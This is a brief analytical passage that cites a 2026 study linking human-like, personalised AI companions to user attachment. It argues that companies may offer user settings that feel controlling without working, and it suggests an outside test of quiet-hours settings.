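*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) describes a study by Hu and colleagues in which people felt more attached to a companion that seemed human-like and personalised. Their sense of control and their trust partly accounted for the association. The study doesn't establish cause, but if feeling in control makes people more attached, a company also has a commercial reason to offer settings. It has less reason to make them work, because a slider that changes little may produce the same feeling as one that changes a lot. To check whether the settings work, an outside tester would need to set quiet hours, stay silent for a month and count the messages that arrive at night.
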